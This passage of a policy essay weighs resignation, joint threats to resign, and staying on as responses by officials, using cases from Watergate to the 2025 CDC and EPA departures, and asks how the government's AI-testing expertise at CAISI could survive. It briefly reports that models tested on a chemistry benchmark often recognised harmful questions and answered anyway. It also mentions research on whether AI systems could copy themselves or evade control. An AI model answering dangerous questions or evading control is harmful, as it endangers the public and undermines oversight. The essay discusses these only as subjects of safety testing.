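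Elections are harder to influence. Good Authority describes experiments in which respondents read that the military favoured the Democratic candidate for president. Independents became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to support him, but partisans did not change their votes. The news probably surprised the independents. They made up about 12 per cent of the sample, so the overall effect was little more than one point.

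A real resignation would probably move opinion less than these experiments suggest. Respondents had to read the message, but most voters would never hear that an engineer had left CAISI. Those who did might also hear the White House's reply.

People may also judge dissent by whom it hurts. In a poll reported by The Washington Times (2018), 77 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats said that whoever wrote the anonymous article of 2018 should have signed it and resigned. The Democrats presumably preferred an opponent of Trump to stay in a position to block him.

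### When a decision changed

In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was seeking White House tapes in the Watergate investigation. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The order then passed to the solicitor general, Robert Bork, who dismissed Cox. The press called these events the Saturday Night Massacre.

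The resignations did not save Cox's job, but they helped undo most of what Nixon had gained by firing him. In Shapiro's account, Richardson and Ruckelshaus helped force Nixon to hand over the tapes and accept a new special prosecutor, and gave the impeachment inquiry its initial push. Firing Cox would have caused an outcry even if no one had resigned, so how much the resignations contributed is uncertain. Both men had been loyal enough for Nixon to put them in charge of the Justice Department, which made it hard to dismiss them as opponents.

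Bork also opposed the dismissal and considered resigning. He later testified that the department would have been crippled if he had left too, and that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had told him to stay. He kept the prosecution team running and appointed Cox's successor, Leon Jaworski. Bork's decision to stay therefore helped the investigation survive, as did the departures of Richardson and Ruckelshaus.

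Threats to resign have sometimes worked faster. In March 2004, the Justice Department's political leaders threatened to resign if George W. Bush renewed a secret warrantless surveillance programme that the department had concluded was illegal. Clark reports that Bush changed the programme to comply with the law. The public learned of the confrontation only later.

In January 2021 Trump planned to dismiss the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and use the Justice Department to overturn the election he had lost. The department's political appointees threatened to resign together, and he gave up the plan. The 23 appointees who resigned after the attack on the Capitol a few days later had no comparable effect. Two of them were cabinet secretaries, who gave up their votes in any attempt to remove Trump under the 25th Amendment.

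A public threat to resign from one senior official can be enough to change a policy. When the Reagan administration planned lie detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information, George Shultz, the secretary of state, said to reporters that he would leave on the day the government told him it didn't trust him. The White House quickly backed down.

### When it did not

James Mattis resigned as defense secretary in December 2018, just after Trump announced that he would withdraw American troops from Syria. His letter stressed his belief in alliances, and it sent a very strong signal because he was a retired general whom Trump had chosen. Some troops stayed in Syria, but senators, allies and other advisers were also pressing Trump to keep them there, and it is hard to find any effect of the letter itself.

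The resignations over Gaza also came mostly from people with no record of opposing the president. At least a dozen officials left Joe Biden's administration between October 2023 and July 2024 because it kept supplying Israel with weapons. Several were his own appointees. Josh Paul, one of the first, had worked on arms transfers at the State Department. Biden held back one shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024, when Israel was preparing to attack the city of Rafah, but most supplies continued.

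These departures were less persuasive than the reasoning in the table suggests they should have been. A signal helps most when people are unsure of the facts, but much of the destruction in Gaza was already on television, and Biden and his critics disagreed mainly about what to do. Stacy Gilbert's resignation added more information. She had helped draft a report to Congress on whether Israel was blocking humanitarian aid, until the State Department removed its subject experts from the work. The final version concluded that Israel was not blocking aid. Gilbert resigned and called that conclusion false. Readers could not have known from the report that the experts had been removed, just as other agencies could not have known what the misleading summary of the virus finding left out.

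In February 2025 Emil Bove, then the second-ranking official at the Justice Department, told prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Sassoon, whom the administration had recently put in charge of the prosecutors' office, refused and resigned. According to CREW, at least six other prosecutors followed within days, and three more left later after superiors asked them to admit wrongdoing. Bove still found a lawyer in Washington to join him in signing the request to dismiss the charges.

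The prosecutors did not save the case, but they may have affected how it ended. The department had asked the judge to dismiss the charges but let it bring them again later, which would have given it leverage over the mayor. Sassoon's letter had warned of a bargain in which Adams would help with immigration enforcement in return for the dismissal. In April the judge, who shared this concern, dismissed the charges permanently.

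Diplomats who resign over wars have a poor record of changing policy. The Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *Resign or Remain* finds that nothing changed after three foreign service officers resigned over the invasion of Iraq in 2003, or after Matthew Hoh resigned over Afghanistan in 2009. According to the paper, three resignations over Bosnia in 1993 did help change policy. Stephen Walker, one of the three, told The Foreign Service Journal (2022) that he left because the government was considering a plan to partition Bosnia, which he thought would reward ethnic cleansing. But the peace agreement came more than two years later, after persistent pressure at home and abroad, so the resignations were at most one influence among many.

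### Why joint threats seem to work better

The game described earlier helps explain the difference between the threats and the resignations. The government gives way only if it values keeping the official (L) more than what it has taken away (1). Suppose five lawyers are each worth 0.4 to the government. It can ignore them if they threaten to leave separately, but if all five threaten together, they are worth 2 and it does better to give way.

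An official who has already left can no longer use the threat of resigning as leverage. Restoring the programme would cost the government 1 and would not bring her back. She can influence the government only through other people, such as voters, judges or members of Congress. A president can also drop an unannounced plan more easily than he can publicly reverse an announced one.

Saunders (2018), in *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War*, suggests another reason private threats can work. Leaders know that the public may take cues from their advisers, so they accommodate advisers to control which cues the public receives. A president may concede more to prevent a damaging resignation than he would once the damage is done.

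The cases fit this explanation fairly well, though not perfectly.

| Case | Did they act together? | Was there still time to stop the decision? | Were they hard to replace? | Did the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and Ruckelshaus, 1973 | One after the other | Yes | No | Not at once, but Nixon later had to retreat |
| Surveillance threat, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mattis, 2018 | No | Yes, though Trump had announced it | Partly | No clear effect |
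| Justice Department threat, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaza resignations, 2023–24 | Mostly not | For future arms supplies | Mostly not | Little |
| New York prosecutors, 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | No, but the judge changed the terms |

Shultz succeeded alone, so officials do not have to act together to succeed. Acting together probably helps mainly by making them harder to replace. It can also be useless, as it was for the 21 technologists who resigned from the government's digital service on 25 February 2025. In a joint letter quoted by CREW, they refused to lend their expertise to DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, which had taken over their office. Musk called them political holdovers who would have lost their jobs anyway. If he meant it, he wanted them gone and would have welcomed a threat to leave.

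When people refuse one at a time, their superiors can also ask someone else. CREW reports that two acting heads of the IRS resigned in protest over sharing data on undocumented residents with immigration officers. The agency went through four heads in three months. By the time the second of the two, Melanie Krause, resigned, the Treasury and Homeland Security departments had already signed a data-sharing agreement.

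There are two reasons not to trust this pattern too much. First, it is easier to tell that officials were hard to replace after the president has backed down than before. In New York, someone who had just watched several prosecutors refuse might have wrongly expected that nobody would sign. Second, the threats that outsiders know about are probably the more successful ones, because an official who threatened to resign, lost and stayed has little reason to tell anyone. The true success rate is therefore likely to be lower than these cases suggest.

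In both 2004 and 2021, the officials also had a strong legal argument. If they had resigned together from the Justice Department, Bush and Trump would have had vacancies to fill, and Congress and the courts would have learned that the government's own lawyers thought it was breaking the law. Officials who threatened to resign over a lawful decision about AI testing could not count on that leverage.

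Officials who threaten to resign together would also face a stronger democratic objection. Feaver (2017), in *Resign in Protest?*, argues that military officers can already give advice within the chain of command, and that if civilian leaders reject it, the country is very unlikely to gain from officers provoking a crisis to publicize their disagreement. Shapiro feared that a cabinet member could force a president to abandon sound options by threatening to leave. The more effective a joint threat is, the more it resembles a veto by unelected officials. Such a veto is easier to justify when the president wants to overturn an election than when he wants fewer tests of AI models.

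Testers might still have more leverage than prosecutors. Bove needed only one signature to drop a case, so he could succeed if a single lawyer was willing, whereas evaluating an advanced model takes a team. CAISI's staff were probably hardest to replace in the spring of 2026, between the alarm over Mythos and the June order on cyber testing. If most of them had said then that they would leave unless they could keep publishing, the White House might have listened. But they would have had to make that demand before anyone told them to stop publishing, and they may not have realized in time that they needed to.

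Another advantage of a successful threat over a resignation is that the people who objected keep their jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) discusses at least six federal prosecutors who left that January after the Justice Department pressed them to investigate Renee Good's widow instead of the immigration agent who killed Good. The essay admires their integrity but calls every principled resignation "an adverse selection", because the people who leave are more scrupulous than those who stay. It compares Richardson's resignation in 1973 to lighting a beacon, and asks who would answer one now.

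## What science agencies lose when experts leave or keep quiet

A government scientist may be the only person in her agency who can run a particular measurement, so if she leaves, the government may lose the ability to make it. A prosecutor is easier to replace, because another lawyer can usually take over the file. Government scientists are therefore probably the closest precedent for CAISI's testers, who are also valuable mainly for what they know. Presidents have more than once put people who opposed a science agency's mission in charge of it. In the best-known early case, the scientists who stayed got new leadership fairly soon.

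### The EPA under Anne Gorsuch

In 1981 Ronald Reagan chose Anne Gorsuch, a conservative state legislator from Colorado, to run the EPA. According to The New Republic, she and the White House cut its budget and staff just after Congress had given it more work. *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), by EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor environmental agencies, reports that the White House budget office first proposed cutting the EPA's operating funds by 36 per cent, and Gorsuch countered with 17 per cent.

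In a debate at the time, published in *Resources* as *The EPA Today and Yesterday*, a critic named Davies said that Reagan had cut the EPA's staff by almost 20 per cent and wanted to spend almost 50 per cent less on research than the agency had spent in 1981. His opponent, Alter, replied that Reagan's budget request shouldn't be compared with Jimmy Carter's last one, because presidents inflate their final requests. That is a fair point, but Davies had compared Reagan's research request with actual spending. The EPA's own figures also show that its staff fell by 17 per cent between 1980 and 1983.

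| Fiscal year | EPA staff |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 13,078 |
| 1981 | 12,667 |
| 1983 | 10,832 |
| 1985 | 12,410 |
| 1986 | 12,892 |
| 1987 | 13,442 |

Some of the staff who stayed worked against Gorsuch. They passed internal budget documents to William Drayton, a former EPA official, who used them to warn journalists and Congress about the planned cuts. Hugh Kaufman, a hazardous waste specialist, openly criticised the agency while working there, and its investigators followed him. Committees of the Democratic-controlled House then investigated Superfund, the agency's programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. In December 1982 the House cited Gorsuch for contempt for withholding Superfund documents on Reagan's instructions.

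As the Superfund scandal grew, the Justice Department announced that it could no longer represent her in this dispute, according to *Scott Pruitt, You've Been Warned*, by the campaign group NRDC. She resigned on 9 March 1983, and her staff bought eight cases of champagne. In a letter published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan told her that some people had attacked her unjustly.

William Ruckelshaus succeeded Gorsuch. He had been the EPA's first head and had later left the Justice Department rather than dismiss Archibald Cox. The Conversation's *Why Trump's EPA is far more vulnerable to attack* credits him and the next administrator, Lee Thomas, with reviving morale, rule-making and research. The strongest case for waiting at an American science agency comes from the EPA, where a scientist who disliked Gorsuch got a better boss in less than two years, under the same president.

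Rebuilding took longer. The agency did not regain its 1981 staff level until 1986, or its 1980 level until 1987. These totals also don't show the loss of experience. Suppose an office has ten testers with six years' experience each, and beginners replace four of them. The office still has ten testers, but their combined experience falls from 60 years to 36.

The scientists who waited also had help that AI testers may not get. Congress had written the EPA's main duties into law, the opposition controlled the House and could demand documents, and toxic waste had already frightened the public. Gorsuch fell partly because of these conditions, not only because her staff were patient. The leaks probably helped investigators know what to ask for, though the committees could have pursued Superfund without them. CAISI, by contrast, began with an executive decision, and Republicans controlled both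 houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026. If CAISI took four years to rebuild, as the EPA did, its staff would miss several generations of AI models.

### Censorship and self-censorship, 2017 to 2021

Trump's first administration also put critics of the EPA's work in charge of the agency. Nearly 1,600 people left in the first 18 months, and the EPA hired fewer than 400. But most scientists stayed, and a survey from the middle of the term gives some idea of what that was like.

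*Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2018 survey sent to over 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies. Several of the researchers worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. About 4,200 scientists replied. Roughly 630 said they had been asked to omit the phrase "climate change" from their work, and about 700 said they had avoided the phrase or the subject without being told to. Nearly four in five had noticed staff losses at their agency.

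The 700 scientists who reported censoring themselves were about 17 per cent of those who replied but 1 per cent of those who received the questionnaire. The true share could be far below 17 per cent if scientists who had censored themselves were more eager to reply, or higher if they were more afraid to. The survey shows that hundreds of scientists changed their work without being ordered to, so counting written instructions would miss much of the censorship.

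The officials who renamed their projects avoided a phrase without abandoning the work. But an outsider who searches for federal research on climate change will not find a project called "environmental mitigation". Similarly, the CAISI engineer might keep tests for loss of human control going by calling them "reliability" tests, but a congressional committee looking for such work might conclude that nobody was doing it.

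### The resignations at the Centers for Disease Control

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases and advises the public on vaccines. Susan Monarez, Trump's nominee, became its director at the end of July 2025, and Trump dismissed her less than a month later. She told a Senate committee that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had demanded that she dismiss career scientists without cause and approve vaccine recommendations before seeing them. Kennedy denied asking for advance approval.

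Several senior scientists resigned within hours of the news, including Debra Houry, the chief medical officer, and Demetre Daskalakis and Daniel Jernigan, who ran the centres for immunisation and for emerging infections. Daskalakis published his resignation letter, and Houry testified to the Senate alongside Monarez. The public therefore learned a good deal about what had happened inside the agency, and learned it much sooner than the British public learned why Elizabeth Wilmshurst had left the Foreign Office.

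The officials who resigned did not get the vaccine policy they wanted. Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, who was not a scientist, became acting director. In December Kennedy's new vaccine advisers voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. The officials had acted together and were hard to replace, which seemed to help in the Justice Department cases. But they left after the decision instead of threatening to leave before it. Kennedy also appears to have wanted some of them gone, so even an early threat might have pleased him.

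The CDC lost many of its other leaders too. *The Cost of Cutting American Science*, by the Partnership for Public Service, reports that the number of career senior executives at the agency fell by 42.9 per cent between December 2024 and February 2026, while the number of political appointees rose to six times its historical average. The agency then went almost a year without a confirmed director. A junior epidemiologist with a warning about a vaccine had far fewer experienced managers to take it to.

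Some staff may have left because they felt unsafe, not because of policy. In August 2025 a gunman angry about the COVID-19 vaccine fired at the agency's headquarters and killed a police officer, according to Government Executive's *Nearly 95k science employees left government as Trump downsized agency workforces* (2026).

### The dissent letters

Other scientists objected in public without resigning. In June 2025, staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, published the Bethesda Declaration, an open letter opposing cuts to research and political interference in it. Later that month, about 270 current and former EPA staff signed a "Declaration of Dissent", and employees of three other agencies wrote similar letters. PEER, an advocacy group that represents some of the EPA signers, compares what happened to signers at the different agencies in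 *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026).

| Agency | What happened to employees who signed |
|---|---|
| NIH | Most faced no action; one spent about six months on paid leave and then returned |
| National Science Foundation | No discipline |
| NASA | No discipline |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | More than a dozen spent eight months on paid leave and then returned |
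| EPA | About 140 went on leave; the agency later dismissed some and suspended most of the others |

The NIH employee on leave was Jenna Norton, who had helped write the declaration. She went back to work in May 2026, but in November the Office of Special Counsel had still not decided her whistleblower complaint, according to *One Year Later, Reinstated NIH Whistleblower Dr. Jenna Norton Is Still Waiting* (2026), by her lawyers at Katz Banks Kumin.

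The EPA's leaders acted against legal advice. On 2 July 2025 Nate Nichols, an EPA employment lawyer, wrote that the First Amendment probably protected the letter and that punishing the signers would carry "significant legal risk", as E&E News' *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning* reports. The next day, the agency told about 140 signers that it was investigating them. It said it had zero tolerance for career staff who undermined the administration's agenda. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin later defended the investigation before Congress.

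According to a letter published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), the EPA dismissed 20 people, seven of them on probation, while PEER counted at least 14 dismissals. So between 10 and 14 per cent of the people under investigation lost their jobs. In the earlier example, the CAISI engineer did better to keep quiet once her risk of dismissal passed 15 per cent. Her risk at the EPA would have been close to that, and probably higher if she was on probation, while at NASA she would have had little reason to keep quiet.

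Six of the dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025). Wagner's *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that seven former employees sued in July 2026, alleging that the agency chose them for dismissal because they had fewer job protections. No court appears to have ruled on their case by early December.

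Avoiding punishment did not give the NIH signers much influence. A year after the declaration, they said that political influence had become entrenched at the agency (Newhouse, 2026, *A year after sounding the alarm*). In a newsletter, NIH staff complained that the agency's leaders still avoided or ignored advice from people with relevant experience (27 UNIHTED, 2026, *Changing policies without staff input is creating foreseeable damage*). The signers are not neutral judges, but they would have had good reason to mention any success.

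The EPA letter did attract attention in Congress, though much of it went to the punishment of the signers. *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers* (Bogardus, 2026) describes a letter from 22 senators to Zeldin. The senators listed the policies the staff had criticised, such as weaker limits on chemicals in drinking water, but asked him only to reverse the discipline.

### How many scientists have left

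Federal science agencies had 113,136 fewer employees in August 2026 than in September 2024, according to an October report by the Partnership for Public Service. That 13.4 per cent fall was only slightly larger than the 12.5 per cent fall across the whole federal workforce. The science agency figures also include personnel and computing staff, and employees of the agency that runs veterans' hospitals.

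The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*, citing the journal *Science*, reports that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, engineering, mathematics or health left the government in 2025. The government classed most of these departures as voluntary, but that category would include anyone who resigned because they expected to be fired.

Staff losses varied widely between agencies. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, found in official personnel data that the National Science Foundation had lost over 30 per cent of its staff, NIH about 20 per cent, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, 17 per cent. Only about 80 of the more than 700 people who left NIST used the deferred resignation programme, so its offer of paid leave explains little of the agency's decline. New recruits made up at most 2 per cent of the workforce at each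 science agency Zhang examined.

The EPA shrank faster in 2025 than it had under Gorsuch. Its staff fell from 16,155 in January to 12,198 in September, according to Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet*. That is a loss of 24 per cent in eight months, compared with 17 per cent over three years in the 1980s. Zeldin had proposed cutting the budget by 54.5 per cent, about three times the cut Gorsuch wanted.

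Congress largely rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science budgets for 2026, but by then many staff had left. In the 1980s a stable budget let the EPA rebuild, but during a hiring freeze an agency can have the money and still be unable to replace anyone. NIST's spending on research contracts more than doubled in 2025 while its staff shrank. Contractors may have taken over some of the work, though the totals do not show what the contracts bought.

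### What leaves with them

An expert can write a manual for her successor, but she may not know which parts of her method matter. In the 2000s the US Energy Department tried to make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, for the first time since the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the department had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with knowledge of it had left. When engineers followed the old process, the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the original version had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity was essential.

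AI testing depends on similar unwritten knowledge. When a model fails to give dangerous instructions, it may be unable to, or the tester may have worded the request poorly. An experienced tester notices when a failure looks like the result of a software fault rather than a lack of ability, and runs the test again. Her replacement could follow the same written procedure, miss the fault and report that the model is safe.

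Agencies can also lose measurements they have repeated for years. In April 2025 the government dismissed about 10,000 health staff, nearly eliminating the CDC's work on asthma and its tobacco office, which had tracked smoking since 1978. Lawsuits and political pressure later brought many health workers back, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health*. Rehired staff can restart a survey, but the data for the years they missed will still be missing. If 12 per cent of adults smoked in 2024 and 11 per cent in 2027, nobody could tell from those two figures whether smoking fell steadily or fell to 9 per cent and rose again.

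Such gaps seem fairly common. In the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026), ecologists and marine scientists reported disruption to long-term monitoring for a second year. Almost 1,000 of the tens of thousands of people who received the survey took part, so it is better evidence that gaps exist than of how many there are. CAISI could have the same problem if it stopped testing for a year. By the time it started again, companies might have withdrawn some of the models it had missed.

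When experts leave, an agency also loses their outside contacts, which are hard to count. Staff at CAISI know which engineer at a company can explain a strange result, and that engineer may share more with someone she has worked with before. A successor inherits the formal agreement with the company but has to earn the engineer's trust.

When staff leave, an agency also loses their memory of past failures. In 2014, toxic algae in Lake Erie led officials in Toledo, Ohio, to tell almost half a million people not to drink their tap water. A federal laboratory on the Great Lakes has since helped to prevent a repeat, but it has now lost 35 per cent of its staff. Because there hasn't been a repeat, a newcomer looking for savings could easily mistake the monitoring for waste.

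### How agencies perform afterwards

The best American evidence comes from 2019, when the Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City and most of their staff refused to go. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2022 that one agency then published fewer reports and the other took longer to process grants. Within about two years, both had largely returned to their earlier size and output. But most of their employees were new and less experienced, and GAO's measures could not show whether the reports were as good.

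A larger study by the economists Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco compared Brazilian towns where the ruling party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. New parties replaced many head teachers and teachers in the schools they controlled, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. The outcomes of close elections are nearly random, so the change of party very probably caused the drop. The drop was small, though, and teaching is a more common skill than testing AI models.

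Evidence from the present cuts is weaker. Forest Service work to prevent wildfires fell by about 40 per cent after staff left, but this work also depends on the weather. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) found that the Energy Department's activity had begun to recover in 2026 but could fall short without more hiring. A shortfall would harm the administration's own plans.

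Agencies therefore seem to recover their ordinary output within a few years if they can hire. Rare skills and interrupted measurements are harder to restore, so the case for staying is stronger for testers with rare skills.

### Comparing silence, dissent and departure

| What the scientists did | What it cost them | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed and kept quiet, 2017–21 | They left out phrases and avoided subjects | Much research continued, but the public could see less of it |
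| Stayed and passed documents to outsiders, 1981–83 | Little if nobody identified them | Congress investigated, and Gorsuch resigned |
| Stayed and signed open letters, 2025 | Nothing at NASA; dismissal for some at the EPA | No clear change in policy |
| Resigned publicly from the CDC, 2025 | Their posts | A Senate hearing, but no reversal on vaccines |

Passing documents to Congress looks best in this table mostly because it coincided with a hostile House and a scandal. The same leaks might have achieved nothing in 2025. Silence may also look worse than it was, because a scientist who kept a survey running without speaking out would not appear in any news report. The people who resigned from the CDC were senior enough for the Senate to call them as witnesses, but a junior tester could not count on being called.

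The open letters allow a fairer comparison, because scientists at several agencies wrote them within a few months, under the same president. Their punishments differed mainly because the agencies had different leaders. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, had called respectful dissent in science productive, while Zeldin ordered an investigation within days. The CAISI engineer could therefore learn more about the risk of signing a letter from how NIST's director has treated critics than from the president's view of civil servants. She would learn much less about whether the letter would work, because neither Bhattacharya nor Zeldin changed course.

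## How government expertise on AI safety can survive a hostile administration

If everyone at CAISI resigned, the government would still have its agreements with AI companies, the NSA's intelligence on foreign hackers and its stored test questions, but it would lose the people who know how to use them together. Officials who want that knowledge to survive a hostile administration can keep it in their own office under another name, move it elsewhere in government, or take it outside government.

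### What would go with the staff

CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often send versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse. Sharing such a version is risky, because anyone who stole it could use it to plan an attack. If the CAISI engineers a company trusted had left, the company could legally stop sharing.

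Classified information about threats would stay with the agencies that collect it. In November 2024 the institute brought several of them into a taskforce on testing AI for national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories among the first members. A chemist at one of those laboratories might know which step in making a nerve agent most amateurs fail at, and a CAISI engineer would know how to test whether a model helps people complete it. If the engineer leaves, she cannot lawfully use that classified information in her next job, and the chemist may have nobody who can turn it into a test.

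Good tests take a long time to write. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score.

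| What the staff built | Time the first version took | What would remain if they left |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | 9 months (November 2023 to August 2024) | The documents, for as long as the companies chose to honour them |
| The taskforce with security agencies | 12 months (to November 2024) | The other agencies' experts and files |
| The chemistry questions | 20 months (February 2025 to October 2026) | The questions, and Scale's own researchers |

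A government that started again could work on all three at once and might finish within two years. It could copy the old agreements, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the process in other fields. But the people who first built the institute worked for a president who wanted it to succeed, and companies might share less readily with a government that had since blacklisted one of them.

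### Money, staff and pay

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts its real budget nearer $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year ($80 million to $90 million), roughly eight times CAISI's appropriation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the ratio as almost six, which includes the loan in CAISI's budget.

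| Amount a year | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for CAISI in 2026 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | The sum a House bill would authorise from 2027 |
| $26 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate for a minimal centre |
| $27 million | The White House's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate for everything the AI Action Plan asks of CAISI |

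Before Mythos appeared, the White House had already requested almost three times as much money for CAISI as Congress had given it. A government can reject most work on AI safety and still be willing to pay for tests. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, proposed an amendment to raise the bill's figure to $100 million but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

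Two rough calculations suggest that CAISI probably has a few dozen staff, so ten resignations could remove a quarter or more of them. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and, according to Transformer, over three times CAISI's workforce. If that ratio holds for technical staff, CAISI has about 30. The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for 43 people if none of it went to computing.

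The gap between federal and private pay makes those resignations likely. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that the highest federal scales stop at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even a typical AI specialist. If the CAISI engineer earns $195,200 and has an offer of $600,000, she gives up about $405,000 for every year she stays. Matching such offers for 30 people would add about $12 million a year to salaries, more than Congress gave CAISI in total for 2026.

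### Presenting safety work as security work

Two weeks after the 2024 election, *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (Haven, 2024) advised the international network of AI safety institutes on how to keep American support. Haven recommended that its members focus on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and give less attention to bias, a subject that Donald Trump and Elon Musk had both denounced. Haven also recommended that they offer to share testing methods and avoid looking like regulators.

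Howard Lutnick gave CAISI a similar remit in June 2025. Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models.

People who welcomed the change thought the staff had kept what mattered. MacKenzie presented it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's core mission, with support from both parties. The following month, the AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, and it might have given none to an office with "safety" in its name. A NIST research consortium also moved away from the language of safety, but FedScoop reports that it kept working groups on AI's risks, bias, and chemical and biological security.

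The new name came months after the threatened dismissals of February 2025, though, so it cannot explain how the office survived them. Recasting the work probably did more to get the staff new assignments than to save their jobs.

Critics thought the staff had kept their jobs but lost part of their purpose. Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. The two countries' descriptions of their work partly support this view. The British institute studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how people could control one that did not, and whether a model could copy itself or evade control. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, mentions cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, the security of AI agents and political bias in foreign models. It does not list loss of control as a subject,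 though some of the work on agents may bear on it.

The word "demonstrable" could narrow the work further. A danger may be impossible to demonstrate until someone has built a test for it, so a strict manager could refuse to fund the test because nobody has shown the danger exists.

Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. It said the institute would not work on bias, but kept its research on how humans might lose control of AI. An office can therefore study this risk under the name of security, if its leaders let it.

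The argument over who sees the results is harder to settle. Lutnick had asked CAISI for unclassified evaluations, and the AI Action Plan called for it to publish, where appropriate, its findings on Chinese censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that those findings were no longer being published. The halt in publication had extended to work that the administration itself had requested.

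Defenders of recasting are probably right that Mythos would have led the government to classify cyber tests whatever CAISI was called. They can also say that some results really would help attackers. But staff who justify their work by national security have a weak reply when security officials want the results kept secret. If their stated job had been to protect the public, they could at least have argued that the public needed to know.

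### Moving to a security agency

The June 2026 order made the NSA the main agency for classified cyber testing. An engineer who moved there would gain access to secret intelligence, secure computers and colleagues who understand hacking. But she would be even less able to inform anyone outside, because the NSA's director decides who sees the assessments. Companies cannot opt out of the assessments, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

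An agency can be assigned a task without getting the people who know how to do it. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. CAISI has an office in San Francisco, close to the AI companies, while the NSA is based in Maryland, and some engineers would presumably resign rather than move. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so an engineer who joined to find dangerous abilities in a model might end up helping to use them.

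Security agencies are not safe from cuts either. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that DOGE had already gutted security teams. According to the Institute for Progress, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. The Energy Department already has weapons laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The department would be better suited to testing AI models for nuclear or biological weapons risks than for deception, because deception tests depend more on access to the models than on classified information.

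The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a research centre run by a contractor. The centre's staff would work for the contractor, so Schedule F and the federal pay scale would not apply to them. Commerce could still decline to renew the contract.

### Secondments and state governments

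Federal agencies can also borrow experts. Under a 1970 law, a university, non-profit or state government can lend an employee for up to two years, and can extend the loan by two more. One federal agency can lend staff to another and keep paying them. CAISI also takes guest researchers.

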